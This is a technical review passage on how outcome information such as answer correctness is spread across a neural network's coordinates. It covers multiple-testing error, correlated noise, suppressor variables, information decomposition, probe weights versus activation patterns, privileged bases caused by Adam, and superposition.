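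The error grows if B's coordinates are part of a wider representation. Adding 3,996 uninformative coordinates raises the threshold to 0.19, and only one or two of the 100 informative coordinates exceed it. Representation A, widened in the same way, would usually have exactly one significant coordinate. The number of significant coordinates is then nearly the same whether the signal is in a single coordinate or spread evenly over 100.

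The coordinates that pass also look more strongly correlated with the outcome than they are. In the 100-coordinate version of B, a coordinate passes only if its measured |r| is above 0.155, which overstates its true correlation by more than half. In a second sample of 500 cases, about 10 coordinates would again pass, but only about one of them would be from the original 10. The representation has not changed, but someone comparing the two lists could easily conclude that the signal is unstable or has moved.

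Controlling the false discovery rate helps when most coordinates are informative. It would identify about half of the coordinates in B if B were tested alone, but only a few if they were tested among 4,096. Collecting more data is more reliable, but a lot is needed. Finding 80 of the 100 informative coordinates among 4,096 with a Bonferroni correction takes about 2,700 cases.

Establishing that a weak signal exists somewhere among the coordinates takes far less data. With 500 cases, the squared correlations of 4,096 uninformative coordinates would add up to about 8.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. B's informative coordinates add about 1.0 to that sum, which puts it 5.5 standard deviations above chance. This is strong evidence of a signal, although hardly any coordinate is significant alone. The standard deviation of 0.18 assumes independent coordinates, so with real data the researcher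 should estimate it by shuffling the outcome labels.

A test on a small sample can miss a weak coordinate even without any correction. He et al. used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Each latent corresponds to a direction in the original representation. One latent that distinguished step-by-step reasoning from direct answering had correlations of −0.02 and −0.06 with whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly under each style of prompt. With 200 grade-school maths problems, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.14, and a test would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about 70% of the time. These results rule out a strong link between the latent and correctness, but not one as weak as B's.

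### Categories and task labels

Two detailed studies of single coordinates measured something other than outcomes. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, June 2026), an earlier version of *The Signs Were Always There*, tested 175 semantic categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, with 50 example tokens each. Nalagatla fed the model each token in the vocabulary on its own, kept only the sign of each coordinate at one layer, and scored how well each coordinate's sign separated a category's examples from all other tokens.

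In Qwen 3.5-4B, a language model with 2,560 coordinates, the best single coordinate for a category had an average AUC of 0.80. The other three language models averaged between 0.77 and 0.84. Counting how many of a category's high-scoring coordinates had the expected sign raised the AUC to 0.981, and a trained probe reached 0.9997. The paper concludes that learning a direction adds "only +0.018 AUC".

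The probe beats a vote among many coordinates by 0.018 and the best single coordinate by about 0.20. The paper also counts 6,962 cases in which a coordinate scored above 0.7 for a category, or about 40 per category. So these categories are encoded across many coordinates, but can be read without learned weights. Even the 0.018 gain is a large reduction in error, since it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.9% to 0.03%.

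The later version feeds each token after a start-of-text marker and reports best-coordinate averages of 0.854 to 0.877. In networks with random weights, the averages are only 0.60 to 0.68, close to the chance maximum, so training seems to produce informative coordinates. But these results are about a token's category, which is a fixed property of the input. They don't show that single coordinates would be as informative about whether a model will answer correctly, which depends on what the model does next.

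Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether a single coordinate could be enough to do a whole task. They fine-tuned eight small language models on five two-way classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then classified new sentences by whether the value of the highest-variance coordinate was above a threshold. For GPT-2, the average score was 79.7 with this one coordinate and 81.9 with the full model. For BERT, a model of similar size, it was 69.4 with one coordinate and 83.6 with the full model.

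A lower-variance coordinate sometimes worked better than the highest-variance one. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, BERT lost more than a fifth of its performance with the highest-variance coordinate but only 0.56% with the one ranked fifth by variance. Results for the same model also varied between tasks. Pythia-410M lost nothing on the question task but dropped from 71.9% to 47.7%, worse than guessing, on a small test of logical entailment.

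Fine-tuning pushed the two classes apart because it trained these networks to output the same labels that Rudman and colleagues read from single coordinates. A large gap between the class averages also increases a coordinate's variance, which may partly explain why the high-variance coordinates predicted the labels well. Language models usually aren't trained to predict whether their next answer will be right, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to encode this.

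### Individual scores for real outcomes

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, scored each latent by how its average differed between Gemma-2-2B's code that passed its tests and code that failed. The score was a t-statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its estimated standard error. They used about half of a set of 1,000 Python problems to choose the latents with the largest scores across all 26 layers, and kept 40% for later analysis. The best latent for predicting correct code had a t-statistic of 5.09, and the best for incorrect code had one of 5.68.

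Those values would be very strong evidence in a single test, but the search covered several hundred thousand latents before filtering. With 400,000 independent candidates, chance alone would typically produce a maximum t of about 4.6. The formula also inflates t because it calculates the averages and spreads from only the cases where a latent is active, but uses the total number of cases as the sample size. For a latent that is active in a quarter of cases, this doubles t.

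The separate problems give better evidence. On these, the two latents had AUCs of about 0.6, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.36, so each seems to hold some real information about correctness, but not much. Latents are directions that another network has learned, so this result doesn't show how informative the model's own coordinates are.

Two 2026 studies scored a model's own neurons, meaning the units in the intermediate computation inside a layer. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons in four open models by how well each one alone predicted, measured by AUC, whether the model would give a false answer to a medical question. They then trained probes on the top-ranked neurons and on random sets of the same size. The probes on top-ranked neurons did better mainly with fewer than about 50 neurons, and the difference had disappeared by about 300. If one neuron held the information, as in representation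 A, most small random sets would miss it and score near chance. Any leak of test cases into the ranking would have favoured the top-ranked neurons, so it can't explain why the random sets did equally well at about 300.

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) found a similar pattern for general factual questions. The study ranked neurons on one dataset of 8,000 examples, then trained probes on the same neurons using two other datasets, which guards against choosing neurons that fit one test set by luck. Random sets of neurons were again competitive with the top-ranked ones, except when the sets were very small. However, the ranking is less reliable because it multiplies the difference in class averages by the size of the neuron's output weights and does not divide by the spread within a class. A noisy neuron with large values can therefore outrank a cleaner one, which may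 have made selection look less useful than it is.

Even an accurate ranking of individual neurons may not identify the best set, because the highest-scoring neurons may repeat the same information. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared neurons that had a high individual AUC for detecting machine-written text with those that a probe selected when it could use all the neurons together. Of the neurons in either set, only 5% to 19% were in both. The two sets could differ in size, which by itself limits the overlap, but overlap this low suggests that a neuron's individual score is a poor guide to what it adds to a probe.

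## How weak dimensions combine into a strong prediction

How well 100 weak coordinates together predict an outcome depends on how their noise is related. Correlations and AUCs computed for one coordinate at a time don't measure this, so two representations can match on all of these scores and still differ greatly in how well a probe predicts the outcome.

### The best weighted sum

Let δ be the vector of shifts, where δⱼ is coordinate j's average over successes minus its average over failures. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how coordinates vary among cases with the same outcome. Its diagonal holds each coordinate's variance, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Assume for now that Σ is the same for successes and failures.

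A probe with weights w computes the sum wᵀh. The class averages of this sum differ by wᵀδ, and its variance within a class is wᵀΣw, so

d′(w) = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

Fisher's linear discriminant analysis gives the weights that make this as large as possible, w = Σ⁻¹δ. *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits* uses the same projection to measure how well a population of neurons distinguishes two stimuli. With these weights, wᵀδ and wᵀΣw both equal δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, and therefore

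d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

If the coordinates' noise is independent, Σ has zeros off the diagonal, and the squared d′ of the whole representation is the sum of the coordinates' squared d′ values. For representation B, the sum is 100 × 0.2² = 4, so d′ is 2 and the AUC is 0.921. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* relies on the same property in the brain, where a measure closely related to d′ adds across populations with uncorrelated activity.

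There is an equivalent formula for correlations. Let r be the vector of the coordinates' correlations with the label, and R the matrix of their correlations with each other over all cases. The share of the label's variance that the best weighted sum accounts for is

R² = rᵀR⁻¹r

With equal numbers of successes and failures, R² = d′²/(d′² + 4), so B has an R² of 0.5.

These formulas are more useful for explaining the total than for measuring it. With 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate of it from 500 cases cannot be inverted. In practice, measuring the total requires a regularised probe tested on held-out cases.

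### Shared noise

Representation C, like B, has 100 coordinates, each with a shift of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, but the noise in any two of them has a correlation of 0.1. Each coordinate's individual score is the same as in B. The best probe still weights all the coordinates equally, and the class averages of the sum still differ by 20. But the variance of the sum rises from 100 to 1,090, because each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of different coordinates adds a covariance of 0.1. The standard deviation therefore rises from 10 to about 33, which lowers d′ from 2 to 0.61 and the AUC from 0.921 to 0.666.

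For n coordinates with the same shift δ and the same pairwise correlation ρ, the general formula becomes

d′² = nδ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches δ²/ρ, which is 0.4 for C. No number of such coordinates can raise the AUC above 0.673, and the 100 in C predict only about as well as nine independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 would lower B's AUC to 0.842, even though 500 cases would be too few to detect it in any one pair. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* also notes that small pairwise correlations can have strong effects in large populations of neurons.

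Shared noise does so much damage in C because it moves all the coordinates up or down together, just as a success does. Suppose instead that successes raise 50 of the coordinates by 0.2 and lower the other 50 by 0.2. A probe can then subtract one half from the other, which cancels most of the shared noise:

| Noise correlation | AUC, all 100 shift up | AUC, 50 shift up and 50 down |
|---|---|---|
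| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 0.1 | 0.666 | 0.932 |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.977 |

*High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* analyses a model with two such pools of neurons and finds that positive correlations can cut discrimination errors by orders of magnitude. So you can't tell from the average noise correlation alone whether the noise hurts discrimination. *The Sign Rule and Beyond* also finds that correlations in neural populations in general can improve coding, worsen it or barely affect it.

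The average noise correlation between neurons can be a poor guide to how much information the correlations remove. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) recorded from the visual cortex of two monkeys while each learned two orientation-discrimination tasks over several weeks. They estimated the information in the neurons' responses, then shuffled the trials to destroy the correlations between neurons and estimated it again. The shuffled estimate minus the original one measures how much information the correlations remove. This difference was close to zero early in training and rose in all four combinations of monkey and task, although average noise correlations did not change systematically.

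The real information also rose in three of the four combinations, so more redundancy didn't mean less information in the recorded neurons. Each neuron had become more informative by itself, and much of the information it had gained was also available from other neurons.

Researchers can apply the same comparison to a network's representation by shuffling each coordinate separately among the successes and among the failures, then training a new probe. If the new probe does much better than the original, shared noise is limiting the prediction. For C, shuffling would raise d′² from 0.37 to 4.

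### The trap of adding squared correlations

The square of a coordinate's correlation with the label (r²) is the share of the label's variance that the coordinate accounts for alone. These shares do not necessarily add up to the share that all the coordinates account for together (R²). In B, each of the 100 coordinates has an r of 0.0995 and an r² of 0.0099. The r² values sum to 0.99, which would mean almost perfect prediction, but the true R² is 0.5.

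The sum is wrong because B's coordinates are correlated with each other over all cases, even though their noise is independent. Successes raise all of them, so a case with a high value on one is slightly more likely to have a high value on another. The correlation between any two is only 0.0099, but each coordinate has 99 others to be correlated with. Including this in the formula gives

R² = 0.99 / (1 + 99 × 0.0099) = 0.99 / 1.98 = 0.5

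With 200 such coordinates, the squared correlations would add up to 1.98, but a share of variance can't exceed 1. The correct R² would be 0.667.

Two coordinates are enough to produce this error. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes two variables that are independent within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and class averages of −1 and 1. Each variable has a d′ of 2 and an r² of 0.5. The two r² values add up to 1, which would mean perfect prediction, but the classes overlap. Together, the variables have a d′ of 2√2 and an R² of 0.667.

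Across all cases, those two variables have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging them reduces the noise, so the pair separates the classes better than either does alone. A researcher who drops highly correlated coordinates might therefore remove a useful one. Guyon and Elisseeff conclude that variables of this kind are not truly redundant. The second variable would add nothing if the two were perfectly correlated within each class, because they would then share the same noise.

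The sum of squared correlations can also be far above or below R². In C, the sum is still 0.99, but R² is 0.084. The sum is too low when a coordinate helps the probe without predicting the outcome on its own.

### Coordinates with no score of their own

Take two coordinates with standard deviations of 1 within each class. Successes raise h₁ by 1 and leave h₂ unchanged, and the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.8. Alone, h₁ has an AUC of 0.760 and h₂ has an AUC of 0.5. Since h₂ mostly repeats the noise in h₁, a probe can use it to remove that noise by computing h₁ − 0.8h₂. The shift in this combination is still 1, but its variance is

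1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

The combined score has a standard deviation of 0.6, so its d′ is 1/0.6 = 1.67 and its AUC is 0.881. The individual dimensions' squared correlations with the outcome add up to only 0.2, while R² is 0.41.

Statisticians call a coordinate like h₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the medical example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a model may predict the disease better if it also uses the patient's age. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), one feature is the label plus noise and another is the noise alone, so subtracting the second from the first recovers the label exactly.

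A language model could easily contain suppressors. One coordinate might rise with both the chance of a correct answer and the length of the prompt, while a second tracks only length. Even if length doesn't predict correctness in the dataset, a probe would benefit from the second coordinate. A researcher who kept only the coordinates with high individual scores would discard the second one. Suppressors may be one reason a joint probe selected so few of the BERT neurons with high individual AUCs.

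The earlier exclusive-or example, in which a case is a success whenever two coordinates have the same sign, is more extreme. Both shifts are zero, so δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is zero and every linear probe scores at chance, yet the two coordinates together determine the label. The formula assumes that both classes have the same covariance, so it doesn't capture the only information here, which is that the coordinates are positively correlated among successes and negatively correlated among failures.

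Guyon and Elisseeff suggest constructing products of features when interdependence seems likely. That works here, but the right pair is harder to find than one good coordinate, because 4,096 coordinates form about 8.4 million pairs. With 500 cases, the largest correlation expected by chance would be about 0.24 among the products, if they are treated as independent, compared with 0.17 among single coordinates.

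*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) combines the two problems in one example. The label depends on whether two hidden signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, but the observed coordinates are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where d is unrelated noise. The best predictor uses the third coordinate to remove d from the other two and then multiplies the results.

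### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory gives names to these arrangements. For two coordinates, partial information decomposition splits what they jointly reveal about the label into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either coordinate. Unique information is available from one but not the other, and synergistic information only from both together. All the information is redundant if the two coordinates are exact copies, and all of it is synergistic in an exclusive-or. The suppressor pair holds 0.375 bits about the label, of which 0.161 are unique to h₁ and 0.214 are synergistic.

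The split is easy to calculate there because h₂ alone has no information. In general it is ambiguous, because three measurable quantities (the information in h₁, in h₂ and in the pair) cannot determine four unknown parts. A further definition is needed, and researchers have proposed several that disagree. The number of parts also grows from 4 for two coordinates to 18 for three and 7,579 for five, so nobody could compute the full decomposition for a real representation.

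Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, get around both problems by calculating only averages that are the same under every definition. Their average degree of redundancy is

r̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y)

It measures how many single coordinates can provide a typical piece of the information. The sum in the numerator counts a piece once for every coordinate that provides it alone, so it counts synergistic information zero times. The average degree of vulnerability is

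v̄ = Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; Y | all the others) / I(X; Y)

This measures how many coordinates a typical piece depends on, in the sense that it becomes unavailable if any one of them is missing. The formulas give these values for the running examples:

| | Sum of single-coordinate information (bits) | Joint information (bits) | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
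| C | 0.72 | 0.06 | 11 | 0.08 |
| Suppressor pair | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.57 |
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

B and C have the same single-coordinate information, but C is far more redundant because its joint information is much smaller. High redundancy therefore doesn't mean a representation predicts well.

With more than two coordinates, r̄ and v̄ can both be low. If any two of three coordinates reveal the label but no single one does, both are zero, because no coordinate is sufficient and none is essential.

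Gutknecht and colleagues measured redundancy and vulnerability in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Three of the hidden layers had five neurons each, with every activation rounded to one of eight levels. Information about the digit generally became more redundant and less vulnerable over training. In all ten training runs, the two deeper layers ended with higher redundancy than the earliest of the three. Silencing one random neuron in a layer on each training pass cut that layer's vulnerability by roughly a factor of 100, with almost no change in accuracy. A neuron's contribution to vulnerability also predicted how much accuracy the network lost without it (rank correlation 0.72).

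They also applied the measures to a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 neurons in a layer. Layers that reconstruct the image had higher redundancy than layers of the same size that compress it. With a narrow middle layer of 12 to 20 neurons, adding neurons raised redundancy and lowered vulnerability. With a middle layer of 128 neurons, vulnerability was practically zero in every layer. This may be partly because the target was the input image itself. Identifying one image out of 10,000 takes only 13.3 bits, so no single neuron among 2,048 is likely to be essential.

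None of these targets is an outcome such as a correct answer. Extending the method to outcomes in language models would be hard because it requires estimating the joint information in thousands of continuous coordinates. A probe can give a lower bound on this information, but an underestimate in the denominator makes r̄ too high.

Averages can also hide a mix of synergy and redundancy. In an example from the same paper, the target has two bits. The first bit is the exclusive-or of two coordinates, and two other coordinates each hold a copy of the second. Both r̄ and v̄ equal 1 for the whole system, as they would if all the information were unique.

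Two representations can also carry the same total information about an outcome but spread it differently across their dimensions. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained digit-recognition networks with and without a penalty that pushes neurons to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5% and standard measures of similarity between representations hardly changed, but a measure based on how individual neurons respond fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

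### Why probe weights are not a map of the signal

A probe's largest weights don't reliably show where outcome information is. The best weights are Σ⁻¹δ, so they depend on the noise as well as on the shifts. In the suppressor pair they are proportional to (1, −0.8), which makes h₂ look almost as informative as h₁.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example in which the uninformative channel has the larger weight. Channel x₁ averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels has a strong negative correlation, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The correlation with the label is 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum. Adding x₂ improves the prediction because it cancels some of the noise in x₁, so its large weight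 is not evidence that it carries the signal.

Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the probe's output is reflected in each channel. For one probe with output ŝ, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance over all cases. This is each coordinate's covariance with the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. The pattern for their example is proportional to (1, 0), as it is for the suppressor pair. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this transformation for the same reason, since raw weights can be large at locations whose only use is to cancel noise.

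In simulations with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues found that unregularised weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true map of the signal, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for patterns. The weights' correlation rose to only 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero and 0.76 with one that shrinks large weights. The number of non-zero weights in a probe doesn't show how many coordinates carry outcome information, because a few weights can be enough to decode a signal present in many channels, and many weights may be needed to remove the noise from a signal present in one.

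For the weights Σ⁻¹δ, the pattern is proportional to δ, the list of shifts between classes. A researcher could therefore have mapped where the signal lies one coordinate at a time, without fitting a probe. The probe is still needed to measure how well the coordinates predict together. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe is an exception because its weights, the difference between class averages, already are the pattern. But it ignores suppressors, so on the suppressor pair it would have an AUC of 0.760, when 0.881 is possible.

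A pattern also has weaknesses. It highlights any coordinate that varies with the probe's output, so if the model gets harder questions wrong more often, the pattern will include coordinates that track difficulty. Because it uses covariance, a coordinate with very large values can dominate the pattern even if its correlation with the outcome is small. Language models do have coordinates with unusually high variance, so it makes sense to look at correlations too.

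A nonlinear probe has no single set of weights to convert, so Gjølbye and colleagues approximate it with a weighted sum near one case, then calculate a pattern from the data around that case. On their three-coordinate example, three standard explanation methods gave substantial importance to the coordinate that contains only noise, while this method gave it almost none. But their proof uses covariances from the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the coordinates would be nearly uncorrelated, with equal variances, so the pattern would again be proportional to the misleading weights.

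## One axis, one direction or several

A paper that calls outcome information "localised" may mean that it lies in one coordinate or along one direction. "Distributed" is even less specific, because it also covers codes like B's, which lie along one direction. Four structures need separate names: one coordinate, one direction across many coordinates, a subspace of several directions, and a curved or otherwise nonlinear code.

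### Telling the four structures apart

A is an example of one coordinate and B of one direction. The examples of the other two structures use two independent coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each with a standard normal distribution over all cases. In the "two requirements" example, a case is a success only if both coordinates are positive, as when a program has to be both correct and fast enough. In the "ring" example, a case is a success only if the point (h₁, h₂) is more than a fixed distance from (0, 0).

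| Structure | Example | AUC, best coordinate | AUC, weighted sum | AUC, nonlinear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | A | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| One direction | B | 0.556 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Several directions | Two requirements | 0.833 | 0.944 | 1 |
| Nonlinear code | Ring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

To test whether outcome information lies along one coordinate or along a direction that combines several, a researcher can pick the coordinate that best predicts the outcome in the training cases and compare its held-out AUC with that of the full linear probe. The two AUCs match for A and differ by 0.365 for B.

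A linear probe uses only one direction, so to test whether the outcome information lies along one direction or several, the researcher has to train one flexible predictor on the probe's score alone and another on the whole representation. If they perform equally well, one direction is enough. In the two-requirements example, no predictor that uses only h₁ + h₂ can exceed an AUC of 0.944, but a predictor given both coordinates reaches 1.

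The researcher can distinguish several ordinary directions from a nonlinear code by constraining the flexible predictor so that a higher score along any direction never lowers the predicted chance of success. The constrained predictor still reaches 1 in the two-requirements example, where it can use the smaller of h₁ and h₂, but not in the ring example, where the chance of success falls and then rises as h₁ increases.

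Training a second probe after removing the first probe's direction from every representation can overstate the number of directions needed to predict the outcome. In the suppressor pair, the second probe still has an AUC of 0.630, but only because its score is correlated with the first probe's. Using both scores together predicts no better than using the first alone.

### Rotating A into B

B is the same representation as A in a different coordinate system. Let Q be a rotation matrix whose first column is (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), which has length 1 because 100 × 0.1² = 1, and let h_B = Qh_A. The shift in A, (2, 0, …, 0), becomes a shift of 0.2 in every coordinate. The noise in A is independent with equal variance, and any rotation leaves it that way. If a probe on A has weights w, the probe on B with weights Qw gives every case the same score:

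(Qw)ᵀ(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = wᵀh

The AUC of the full probe therefore stays at 0.921, while that of the best single coordinate falls from 0.921 to 0.556. Rotating only some of the coordinates gives anything in between:

| Coordinates that share the shift | Shift in each | AUC of each | AUC of the full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.921 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.611 | 0.921 |
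| 100 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.921 |

The number of coordinates that hold the information depends on the choice of coordinate system. A rotation can change that number, but it doesn't change the number of directions, because it maps each direction to a single direction.

Some fitting choices make the result depend on the coordinate system. A penalty on squared weights is the same in A and B, because rotation doesn't change the length of w. A penalty on absolute weights favours A, where the best weights can be (1, 0, …, 0) and add up to 1. The same weights rotated into B are 100 values of 0.1 and add up to 10. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before fitting, as Di Cicco did, also depends on the coordinate system.

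### When single coordinates deserve attention

Coordinate counts are arbitrary only if nothing in the network or its training favours one coordinate system over another. Researchers call a favoured coordinate system a privileged basis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a simple network that has no privileged basis and computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices. We can rotate the representation W₁x by any rotation matrix O and then undo the rotation without changing the function, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. The function therefore gives us no reason to choose one set of coordinates over another.

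Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which breaks this symmetry. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with 0, turning (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). The units to which a layer applies such a function therefore have a privileged basis, and it makes sense to examine them one at a time.

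In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the hidden state that passes between layers is a running vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that layers read and write this vector through matrices that could absorb any rotation. If the coordinates are arbitrary, a feature should contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 2 along one direction would shift a typical coordinate by about 0.03, giving that coordinate an AUC of 0.509.

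Trained transformers don't fully behave this way. Earlier work found residual-stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point. They also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. If features point in random directions, the entries of a representation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

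Elhage and colleagues then tried to find what causes the outliers. The outliers remained after they removed the basis-dependent parts of the model's normalisation step. Rotating a finished model barely changed its performance, and models trained with random rotations built in did as well as the baseline, so transformers don't need special coordinates to work. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main suspected cause.

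Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. On the first step, it moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. For a gradient of (5, 0), the step is along (1, 0). If we rotate the problem so that the gradient becomes (3, 4), the step is along (1, 1), but rotating the original step would put it along (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary gradient descent steps along the gradient, so its steps rotate with the problem.

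Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The model was tiny, but *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports the same explanation with a different experiment. Computing Adam's running averages in a rotated coordinate system almost eliminated the outliers.

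*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor depend on the coordinate system, as Adam does, while gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo do not. Singh also trained transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. With Adam, the copies diverged on the first step, and by the end of training the matrix products that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%.

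A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that its coordinates predict outcomes. *S2D* (2026) argues that the extreme magnitudes are mostly by-products of optimisation that the model doesn't need. A more direct check is to rotate the representation at random many times, select the best coordinate each time on training cases, and compare its held-out AUC with that of the best original coordinate. For A, the best original coordinate would score 0.921 and the best rotated one typically about 0.65. The rotated figure is higher than 0.556 because a random rotation spreads the shift unevenly. If a real network's coordinates do no better than rotated ones, we learn little about the network by counting its informative coordinates.

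Researchers can also check whether separately trained networks learn similar coordinates. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image-recognition networks and found that their axes matched better than chance, even across different architectures and training data. This is evidence that the coordinates are not fully arbitrary, but most of the information could still lie along directions that mix several axes.

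### Predictive models that leave the basis free

Joint-embedding predictive models learn by predicting representations instead of words or pixels. An encoder f turns part of a scene into a vector, and a predictor p uses that vector to predict the encoder's vector for another part or a later moment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, show that at zero prediction error this objective leaves the coordinate system completely open. For any invertible matrix A, replace the encoder and predictor with

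f_A(x) = Af(x) and p_A(z) = A p(A⁻¹z)

The old prediction error e becomes Ae, so an error of zero stays zero. A rotation also keeps a non-zero error the same size, but other matrices can change its size. For example, shrinking every vector by a factor of 10 cuts the squared error by a factor of 100. So the full freedom to choose A holds exactly only when the error is zero.

An invertible matrix can stretch and skew a representation as well as rotate it. It can change the coordinates' variances, their correlations with each other and the angles between directions, but not how well the best linear probe predicts the outcome. The shift δ becomes Aδ and the noise covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so

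(Aδ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on different views of the same scenes and found that a matrix W mapped one model's representations approximately onto the other's. They could then move a linear probe from the first model to the second without retraining it, by replacing its weights a with (W⁻¹)ᵀa. The probe would transfer even if one model held an outcome in a single coordinate and the other spread it across all of them.

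An additional training constraint can reduce the freedom. LeJEPA also trains the representations to follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers a world whose hidden variables are independent and normal, and change between views by a linear rule plus noise. It proves that the best representation then recovers those variables up to a rotation or reflection. If one hidden variable determined whether a robot would succeed, an encoder could give that variable its own coordinate or spread it over all of them and score equally well on this objective.

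These results apply only to the objective. The architecture or training algorithm could still favour certain coordinates, as Adam does in transformers, so the rotation check is worth running.

### More features than coordinates

Superposition is another reason single coordinates may be hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes it as a layer of dimension n linearly representing many more than n features (properties of the input). At most n directions can be at right angles to each other, so some feature directions must overlap.

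*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example of five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. If two neighbouring features are both active with a value of 1, reading along one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. Bau describes a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets, which divides the feature's squared length by its total squared overlap with all the features, including itself. Each of the five features here gets 0.4 of a dimension. The number of directions that can fit in a space with no pair overlapping by more than a fixed amount grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

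Superposition is only useful if features are rarely active together. Bau describes experiments in which small networks compressed artificial features into fewer coordinates and then reconstructed them. Linear networks and networks whose features were active most of the time kept the most important features and dropped the rest. Networks with a nonlinearity and rarely active features stored more features than they had coordinates.

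The same applies when one of the features is an outcome. Suppose an outcome direction has a shift of 2 and noise with a variance of 1. It overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other independent features, which take the value +1 or −1 when active. If all of them are always active, they add 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the variance along the outcome direction, which lowers d′ from 2 to 1.41. If each is active in 1% of cases, they add only 0.01.

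A spread-out code isn't enough to show superposition. Researchers often cite polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as evidence of it, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these also appear when features at right angles are rotated away from the coordinate axes. If 100 such features were rotated in a 100-coordinate space, each neuron could respond to many of them, even though their directions wouldn't overlap. The survey therefore defines superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each feature.

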